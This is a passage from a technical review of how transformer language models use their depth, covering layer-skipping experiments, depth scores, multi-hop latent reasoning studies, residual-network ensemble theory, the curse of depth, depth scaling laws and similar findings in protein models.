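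They then took the cosine of the angle between each update and the stream. A negative value means the layer removes some of what the stream already contains, a positive value means the layer strengthens that content, and a value near zero means the layer writes something new. The cosine was close to zero at the first layer, mostly positive over the next layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive near the middle, at about the layer where the updates shrank.

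Csordás and colleagues caution that features may overlap in superposition, and that an update which erases one thing and writes another will appear only as erasing. Normalization also complicates the interpretation, because the part of an update that points along the stream doesn't change the normalized input to later sublayers. The change of sign marks a transition between two kinds of layer, but we can infer little from it about what either kind computes.

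### Skipping one layer and watching the others

To measure how layer $s$ affects a later layer $l$, they ran each prompt twice, the second time without layer $s$. With a tilde for the second run, the effect is

$$E(s,l) = \max \frac{\lVert u_l - \tilde u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert}$$

where the maximum runs over all token positions and all prompts. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ wrote the same update as before, and a value of 1 means that its update changed by as much as its own length. They chose the maximum over the average because some late layers might matter only in the rare cases that need a deep computation.

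Because these values are maximums, a single odd token can produce a high one, so high values reveal little about typical text. Low values are stronger evidence because they mean that no token in any prompt caused a large change. Skipping a layer in the second half gave mostly low values, although it affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. However, ten maths problems are a small sample and may miss rare uses of a layer.

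In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues isolated the effect on later tokens by skipping layer $s$ only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring changes only after it. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what it computed at later positions, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few layers near the top. They conclude that the late layers refine the prediction for the current token and don't compute results that later tokens reuse.

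Some of this decline is built into the architecture. A layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it, so the last layer can't affect them, and layer 70 can do so only through the ten layers above it. But that would make the effect fade gradually towards the top, and it fell sharply around the middle. The test also keeps the text fixed. When a model writes, its late layers help choose each token, which becomes input to every later position, so they can still influence the rest of the answer.

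To find direct connections, they subtracted layer $s$'s update from the input of one later layer at a time and didn't let the change spread further. A few pairs of layers stood out, often far apart. These pairs could be parts of mechanisms such as induction heads, in which one layer prepares information that a later one looks up.

The division into halves doesn't fit every model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on what earlier layers had computed at previous positions. The model combined information from different positions only from around layer 40 of 64, much of it through a single layer. It also used all its layers, and the late ones contributed more than the early ones.

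### A score for how deep the computation goes

If a model solves a problem in steps within one pass, each step has to happen in a later layer than the step it depends on, so harder problems should make more use of the later layers. Csordás and colleagues first looked for this in single examples. They replaced the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the last layer at which the answer still depended on that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of Llama's layers, and those used in later steps didn't matter for any longer than the rest. The Qwen models used more layers, but again the same number of layers for every step.

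For a more systematic test they defined a depth score:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$, so $d$ is the average layer number weighted by importance. They calculated $d$ for MATH, a set of problems with difficulty levels, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining several facts, with 20 random examples per level. The value of $d$ didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts in either the Llama or the Qwen models.

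Twenty examples per level could reveal a large shift but not a small one. The score is also based on effects on later positions, so a late layer that completes a calculation just in time for the next token barely contributes to it. The questions were random, so the model may not have been able to answer the harder ones, and a model that fails a four-step question may never have carried out four steps.

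Csordás and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Its late layers then seemed to matter more, but in individual examples the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Small models they trained from scratch used more layers for later steps, most clearly MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers.

### Are deeper models stretched versions of shallow ones?

A deeper model might use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one can't do, or it might do the same work in smaller steps. To distinguish between these, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. This took more than 1,300 maps and 80 days of GPU time.

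The stream at each depth in the small model best predicted the stream at the same relative depth in the large one, such as halfway through both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

This evidence is weaker than the skipping experiments. The diagonal shows which layers resemble each other most, not how much of the larger model's activity the maps explain. If the larger model did everything the smaller one does plus something extra, the diagonal would remain and the extra part would be in the prediction error. The comparison also covered only one pair of models. Across 132 open base models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after adjusting for width, although the models also differ in their training.

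### Scale, reasoning training and difficulty

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used two of these patterns to define three measures of effective depth. The first is the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens to find the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the first layer that passes the top-five overlap threshold used in the study of table questions. They applied all three measures to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and to versions that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

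The table gives the first two measures as a percentage of each model's layers, for passage endings (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24).

| Model | Cosine: HellaSwag | Cosine: GSM8K | Cosine: AIME24 | KL: HellaSwag | KL: GSM8K | KL: AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61% | 61% | 61% | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| R1 version | 64% | 61% | 64% | 75% | 7% | 89% |
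| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| R1 version | 56% | 65% | 65% | 85% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69% | 73% | 73% | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| R1 version | 67% | 67% | 73% | 92% | 88% | 91% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow. If anything, it rises a little, so larger models don't use a bigger share of their layers for refinement. On HellaSwag, the sign change moves from layer 16 of 28 to layer 43 of 64.

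Training on long chains of reasoning didn't raise the ratio either. This is plausible because a model that writes out its steps doesn't have to fit as many of them into each token. It also limits what the comparison of tasks can show, since a competition problem may need a long solution, but most of its tokens can be easy to predict, and the measures average over all of them. In the 14B and 32B base models, however, the sign change came three layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but no later on AIME24 than on GSM8K.

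Estimates of effective depth depend heavily on how it is defined. On HellaSwag, the effective depth of Qwen2.5-32B is 69% by the cosine measure, 95% by KL divergence and 97% by token overlap. For the smallest R1 version on GSM8K, the KL criterion puts the effective depth at layer 1, which is evidently an artefact of the threshold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the two that use the logit lens.

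### Family stories with a known number of links

Curth and colleagues argue that earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They avoid both problems by using family stories. Each story states a chain of 2 to 10 relations, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to work out the missing last word in one pass. They wrote 100 test stories for each chain length and tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

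With the logit lens, most small models showed no difference between short and long stories in the layer where correct answers began to appear, and they answered poorly on both. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. On ten-link stories, Phi-4-Reasoning was right up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the plain-text prompt didn't suit a model trained on a chat format.

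They also traced where the information about one relation was at each layer. They changed a single word in a story, say "brother" to "uncle", and ran both versions. Then they repeated the run on the changed story with one vector, at one layer and one position, copied from the original run. The recovery score measures how far this restores the original answer:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

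where $\Delta$ is the original answer's logit minus the changed answer's logit. At early layers, copying the vector at the changed word restores the answer. Once the information has moved elsewhere, that stops working, and copying the vector at the final position starts to work instead.

In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. In stories with only sibling relations, it also began to arrive at the final position earlier, but this didn't happen in stories with a wider range of relations. So the pretrained models adapted to longer chains partly by starting sooner, which leaves more layers for the remaining computation. A depth score based on a shift towards later layers would miss this. The evidence is modest, with at most 30 stories per setting.

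Fine-tuning made the adaptation clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either with LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention matrices, or by changing all the weights. With both methods, the models mixed information from different positions over a wider range of layers when the chain was longer. Only the fully fine-tuned models reached the correct answer at later layers for longer stories.

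Full fine-tuning raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.2 to over 1,000, compared with 14.5 after LoRA. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories longer than those in training, while the LoRA models handled them adequately. A model that must still predict ordinary text may not be able to devote its early layers to family relations, which could be one reason why ordinary models show so little adaptation.

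The number of links is also an imperfect measure of the depth a story requires. Relations can largely be combined in any grouping, so a model could merge eight of them into four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of the seven needed to merge them one at a time. Facts chained from memory can't be merged this way, because each lookup depends on the one before.

### Two facts in one pass

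Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step lookups in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model still answered correctly when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed, because the model might be guessing or relying on a familiar association.

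To see when each name became available, they used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one run into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared in questions the model answered correctly.

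| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Final answer | Failures that back-patching could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

The order fits a two-step computation. But the method found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of these cases, so it doesn't show how the model reached the other answers.

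The last column covers questions that a model answered incorrectly even though it had stored both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that the bridge entity had become available too late, after the layers that store the second fact. They took the vector at the last token from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and ran the model from there, so that the vector went through some layers a second time. Back-patching at the last token, as this is called, corrected 36% to 62% of the failures, and doing the same at the end of the first hop corrected 32% to 66%.

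These are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some of the repairs may be luck. The timing evidence is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared later in failures (layer 11.9) than in successes (layer 8.9), but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

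Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, call the underlying problem depth-local storage, meaning that facts stored in early layers are out of reach by the time the second lookup happens. Running the same layers twice helps, but it didn't fully solve the problem in their experiments. The bridge entity could often be decoded almost perfectly after the first pass, but its vector was poorly aligned with the embedding of the entity's own token. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly cites evidence that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has retrieved.

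Having too few layers can't fully explain why models fail to combine facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used fine-tuning to teach invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their original training. The number of layers was the same in both cases, so how a model learned a fact must matter too.

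Anthropic's attribution graphs show single cases in more detail. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, builds a replacement model in which more interpretable components imitate the original's MLPs, and traces which features lead to which others. Anthropic's researchers used this method to follow how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut ran alongside it. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did influence the output. However, each graph describes only one prompt and inherits any errors in the replacement model.

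### Longer chains without written reasoning

The order of steps is harder to see in questions with more than two hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared first, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them.

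Shortcuts could produce the same inversion. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that the first entity and the answer may have appeared together in the training data, or the model may guess a common answer. The four-hop questions a model gets right may mostly be ones it can answer this way. Llama 3 8B answered 275 four-hop questions correctly and failed another 397 although it could recall every fact involved. If shortcuts are common in MQuAKE, they would also help explain why the depth score didn't rise with the number of hops.

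In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models with reasoning switched off, excluding chains with a direct link between non-neighbouring entities. When DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four hops and 29% at six.

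Depth-local storage could explain why models do better with facts in the prompt. Attention can read the prompt in every layer, whereas a fact in the weights may be available only in some. But matching names in a prompt is also easier than recalling a fact, so storage may not account for the whole gap. Difficulty also depends on more than the number of hops. Given a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, the same three models could name a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. This task requires ruling out direct neighbours as well as following links.

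Even two hops with facts in the prompt can be hard for a less trained model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those other people was born. No model reliably beat guessing, which gives 33%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

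The strongest closed models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. Four-hop accuracy was at or near chance for every model. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used the prompt to suppress it and notes a small chance that some hidden reasoning remained.

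Gemini achieved these scores with filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without it, the model scored 46% and 18%. Filler adds positions but no layers, and the model can't write intermediate results into it because its text is fixed in advance. So the longest possible chain of dependent steps stays the same. Some of the failures without filler must therefore have had a cause other than too few layers, perhaps too few parallel attempts to retrieve a fact.

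In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new prompts and compared two OpenAI models with reasoning switched off. One group of questions referred to a capital whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions identified the capital in four ways, each adding a step to the previous one.

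| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. One suggested cause is looping, in which a model runs some layers more than once and so has another chance to retrieve facts from the early ones. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) cites a report of such a design by The Information, and a reply from OpenAI researchers that they had limited the looping. This explanation fits the back-patching results well, but Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways, and outsiders can't turn the looping off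 to test it.

### Why the averages barely move

A model can carry out sequential steps in one pass even if its late layers hardly build on one another. When the six models studied by Biran and colleagues answered correctly, both the bridge entity and the final answer appeared by about the midpoint. In Llama 3 70B they appeared at layers 27 and 31 of 80, well within the first half, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers build on each other's output in Llama 3.1 70B. The MLPs in Llama 3 70B began to promote the answer as the top token much later, at layer 68 on average. Most of the second half may therefore be used to turn an answer that is already present into a prediction.

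A circuit can also cross many layers without changing an average over all of them much. Suppose that skipping any of the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model has an effect of 1, and skipping any of the last 40 has an effect of 0.1. The depth score is then 24.1. If a harder question makes layers 46 to 50 four times as important, the score rises only to 24.9. With 20 random examples per level, a shift of less than one layer would be hard to distinguish from random variation, even though those five layers might decide whether the answer is right.

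## Why layers might be redundant: theory and scaling laws

Researchers have proposed several theories for why a trained model can lose a layer and still predict much the same text. The oldest comes from image recognition and is based on residual connections.

### Many paths through the same layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained their deletion results by writing out everything a residual network computes. With $f_i$ for the function that gives layer $i$'s update, three layers compute

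$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

At each layer of a residual network, information can go through the layer or around it, so three layers give eight paths from input to output, and $n$ layers give $2^n$. Deleting a layer removes the half of the paths that run through it. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

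In a 110-layer image network made of 54 residual blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. Training relies on shorter paths. The gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through, and most of it came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

When Veit and colleagues deleted more and more blocks, or swapped more random pairs, the error rose smoothly. An ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged, also gets worse smoothly as it loses members. But the number of remaining paths predicts the error poorly. Deleting one block halves the number of paths and barely changes the error. Deleting ten leaves about a thousandth of the paths ($2^{44}$ out of $2^{54}$; the paper's "roughly $10^{-6}$" is a slip) and raised the error to around 20%. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) lists 6.4% for an intact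 network of this type.

That paper also tested the idea by building shallow networks with several residual functions side by side in each block. With the same number of parameters as the 110-layer network, a 14-layer version misclassified 6.4% of images and an 8-layer version misclassified 7.4%. Most of the 110 layers evidently didn't have to run one after another to sort small images into ten classes, although accuracy fell with only eight layers.

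The ensemble picture is only approximate, and Veit and colleagues themselves write that residual networks are not strict ensembles. The paths share layers, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble are separate models. The paths also don't simply add up, because $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ equals $f_2(y_0) + f_2(f_1(y_0))$ only if $f_2$ is linear. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, work out what the sum looks like instead. They multiply each layer's output by a number $\lambda$ and expand the result in powers of $\lambda$:

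$$R(z) = z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

In the first sum, every layer reads the same original input. The second sum has a term for each pair of layers, giving the effect of layer $i$'s output on what layer $j$ adds. Each term uses the derivative $F_j'$, so it is a linear approximation to running layer $j$ on layer $i$'s output. The terms after the second sum contain higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret. Swapping two layers leaves the first sum unchanged, so only the second sum and the terms after it can make a swap harmful.

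A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so the ensemble picture holds only if $\lambda$ is small enough to limit the sum of the pair terms. With $\lambda = 1/n$, the first sum becomes an average and the second stays bounded. Dherin and Munn could train image networks with thousands of layers this way without any normalization, but values closer to $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave better test accuracy. At that scale, the combined contribution of pair terms that point in unrelated directions doesn't shrink as the network gets deeper, so the better accuracy may come partly from layers building on each other.

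A transformer has no such $\lambda$, but the length of an update relative to the stream has a similar effect. The formula can't show how much the pair terms matter in a trained language model, but *Transformer Layers as Painters* provides a hint. Running Llama2-7B's middle layers in parallel removed the pair terms within that block, and performance fell most on maths problems. However, averaging the layers' outputs also shrank the first sum, so the missing pair terms may not explain the whole drop.

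### The curse of depth

The path view treats all layers alike, so it doesn't explain why the late layers of language models often seem to matter least. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to Pre-LN, which lets the residual stream grow while each layer's output stays about the same length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which the updates are independent and each has length 1. Their squared lengths add up, so the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. After 64 layers, the next update is about one eighth as long as the stream.

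The same growth weakens a layer's response to changes in its input. The derivative of a sublayer together with its residual connection is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\Big) = I + f'(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

Normalization divides by the length of $x$, so the last factor shrinks as the stream gets longer. This leaves mostly the identity matrix $I$, so a small change in the layer's input passes through almost unaltered.

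The faster the stream grows, the more serious this is. Sun and colleagues show that its variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, assuming for simplicity that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed. Their strongest conclusion assumes exponential growth. In that case, the departures from the identity add up to a finite total, so beyond some depth any number of extra layers would do almost nothing.

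But exponential growth is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a sublayer with a normalized input can't produce an output above a certain length. The stream's length can then grow at most in proportion to the number of layers, and its variance with the square of that number. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth of the variance. Exponential growth would require ever larger weights in later layers, and those layers' updates would no longer be small compared with the stream. If the variance grows linearly or quadratically, a layer's departure from the identity falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{l}$ or $1/l$, respectively. The sum of either keeps rising as layers are added, so the late layers can still do a lot together, even though each does less than an early one.

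The measurements support this milder version. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained Pre-LN models of the same width but different depths. In deeper models, the variance at the last layer was higher and the layers scored lower on measures of usefulness. *LayerRoPE* reports that Pre-LN models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single run. DeepSeek has only 61 layers, so this limit may hardly affect current models.

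Sun and colleagues also plotted the derivatives of Llama2-7B's layers and found that the matrices look more like the identity with depth. These plots can mislead because they average over tokens, so effects with opposite signs cancel. Small off-diagonal entries can also add up, since Llama2-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions. If all 4,095 off-diagonal entries in a row were 0.016, their combined norm would be about the same as that of a single diagonal entry of 1. A layer that adds the same vector to every input would also have a derivative of exactly $I$, however long that vector was.

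The best evidence from Sun and colleagues is a pair of 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalize. In the Pre-LN model, deleting almost any layer after the first barely changed accuracy on a set of easy science questions. In the Post-LN model, early layers were dispensable and late layers mattered more. Where a model normalizes therefore strongly affects which layers are redundant, but it may not be why redundant layers exist, since the Post-LN model had some too. The test was also multiple choice, which often hides damage. As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose dividing each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's depth, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this did not improve the use of depth on three diagnostics.

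### Whether extra layers work by averaging

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as the model or its training data grows. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) separates the effect of depth from that of width and compares the result with three accounts of what additional layers do.

| Account | What an extra layer does | How the depth-limited loss falls with depth $\ell$ |
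|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Adds a higher level of abstraction | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Divides a smooth path into smaller steps | Typically as $1/\ell^3$ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Adds another imperfect estimate of the same change | Typically as $1/\ell$ |

They measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turns the residual stream, using two million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, while most layers in between turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. For the other 0.4%, the stream stopped turning early, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents. Massive activations probably explain this, because a vector dominated by a few huge, constant entries hardly turns when a layer adds a normal update.

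In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the residual stream by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's number of layers. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against compositional assembly, in which deeper models would keep the same early layers and add new kinds of layers after them. If compositional assembly were true, they would also expect the stream to stop changing early for simple inputs. However, the angle doesn't show what a layer computes. Two layers can turn the stream equally far while computing entirely different things, and a layer can still turn it after the top token has settled.

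Successive updates were nearly at right angles to each other, so the stream doesn't follow a smooth path. The layers could still be averaging estimates of the same change, because the updates need only a small shared part for this to work. Suppose each update has a cosine of 0.1 with every other, an angle of 84 degrees. Over 30 layers, the shared parts add up to 9.5 update lengths and the unrelated parts to only 5.2.

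The $1/\ell$ law follows from how errors average out. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers contributes $1/\ell$ of the required change plus an error $e_l/\ell$. The final state then misses its target by

$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{l=1}^{\ell} e_l$$

If the errors are independent with mean zero and mean squared length $s^2$, the mean squared length of this sum is $s^2/\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the target, so this part of the loss is proportional to $1/\ell$.

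To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues fitted

$$\mathrm{Loss} = L_0 + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the width, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L_0$ is the loss that no model could avoid. They used 203 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, after leaving out the 40 with the highest loss. The depth exponent came out at $1.2 \pm 0.3$, or $1.1 \pm 0.2$ when they didn't count the first and last layers. The width exponent was $0.98 \pm 0.08$.

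Doubling the depth would therefore halve only the depth term, $b\,\ell^{-\beta}$. If a 32-layer model has a loss of 2.50 nats, of which 0.10 is due to limited depth, 64 layers would lower the loss to 2.45 and 128 layers to 2.425.

The fit is good, with an average error of 0.4%, but the depth exponent is less certain than the small error might imply. The Chinchilla models get deeper as they get wider, roughly as $\ell \propto m^{0.67}$. Across these models, the fitted depth term falls as $m^{-0.80}$ and the width term as $m^{-0.98}$, and curves this similar are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues also refitted the model to 200 random resamples of the data and got an average exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That is much narrower than the fit's own error of 0.3, for no clear reason, so the wider range is safer to use. They acknowledge that they assumed the form of the equation and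 did not derive it.

A toy model gives some support to the averaging account. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention, 6 to 48 layers deep, to imitate a random 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers were all different, the small networks' loss fell roughly as $1/\ell$, their layers' updates were nearly at right angles to one another, and the angle by which each layer turned the stream shrank with depth, as in the language models. When the larger network's layers were identical, so that its stream followed a smooth path, the loss fell as $1/\ell^3$ after enough training.

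Before that, though, the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1, especially when the target predictions were nearly certain. Such targets are common in language modeling, and many Chinchilla models were far from fully trained. An exponent near 1 can't by itself rule out a smooth path, so the angles between updates are the stronger evidence.

Averaging fits some of the deletion and replacement results. Replacing a block of layers with copies of its centre layer repeats one layer's error, so the errors can't cancel, and this was the most damaging change to Llama2-7B. But averaging alone predicts that deleting a single layer should be almost harmless, because averaging over 31 layers instead of 32 would raise the depth-limited loss by only about 3%. In Garcia's tests, deleting even the least damaging layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity by 9.2%, which is a 0.088-nat increase in loss. That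 would be a 3% increase only if the depth-limited loss were about 2.7 nats, but the model's entire loss on Wikipedia text was about 2.6 nats in Su and colleagues' tests. Layers must therefore do something that the others don't, or removing one must disturb the layers above it.

### An effective depth below two

Numbers that seem to show how little depth a model uses need a baseline. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define effective depth by how similar the residual stream is at different layers. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations and ranges from 0 to 1. With $s_{ij}$ for the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, their definition comes to

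$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals the number of layers if the states at different layers have nothing in common, and 1 if they are all the same.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the measure gives 1.47. It would be easy to conclude that the other 30 layers are idle, but Gahtan and colleagues prove that even a model whose layers all do different things would score below 2. Suppose that every update is equally large and unrelated to all the others. The state after layer $i$ is the sum of the first $i$ updates, and a later state $j$ contains the same $i$ updates plus $j - i$ new ones. Their CKA is $i/j$. The denominator in the definition then simplifies to

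$$L + 2\sum_{i<j}\frac{i}{j} = L + \frac{L(L-1)}{2} = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

so the effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$. That is 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2, however many layers the model has.

The table compares the measured values with this baseline and with untrained versions of the same models, which have random weights. The values for random weights are approximate because they are calculated from rounded ratios.

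| Model | Layers | Effective depth | With unrelated updates | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 1.4 |

A model with random weights can't predict text, yet it scores about the same on this measure as a trained one, so the low value comes mostly from adding updates to a running sum. Dividing by the number of layers makes the measure even more misleading. Among five Qwen3.5 models, those with the lowest ratio had the highest MMLU scores ($r = -0.90$), largely because the bigger models also have more layers.

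Fifteen of the 16 trained models scored 20% to 44% below the baseline. Gahtan and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to correlation between the updates, because the gap remained after they accounted for differences in the updates' sizes. Averaging would produce such correlation, but layers can also write in similar directions for other reasons. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, scored 2.30. Its score fell below the baseline when the researchers gave every token's vector the same length before averaging over each text, so unusually long vectors at the first position had probably inflated it.

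CKA also does not detect rotations of the stream, and Gahtan and colleagues averaged the activations over whole passages, which hides what happens at single tokens. They found CKA much worse than Block Influence for choosing layers to prune.

### The same pattern in proteins

If redundant late layers came from the statistics of human language, models of other data shouldn't have them. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 26 protein models from seven families. These transformers treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids, of which there are about 20. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in masked ones, and others are diffusion models.

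The researchers skipped one layer at a time at some positions and measured how much the later layers changed at other positions. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect, and the difference between earlier and late layers was usually clearer in larger models. In ESM2, a widely used masked model, the pattern was clear at 150 million parameters and above. A tuned lens also showed that the predictions gradually approached their final form.

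Siji and colleagues then used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. In ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters, the predictions were already good by the middle layers and improved little towards the end.

The pattern therefore doesn't require human language or next-token prediction. That makes the architecture a more likely cause, but protein and language models also both learn to predict tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and their last layers have to turn an internal state into probabilities. Most of the skipping experiments also used only 40 proteins.

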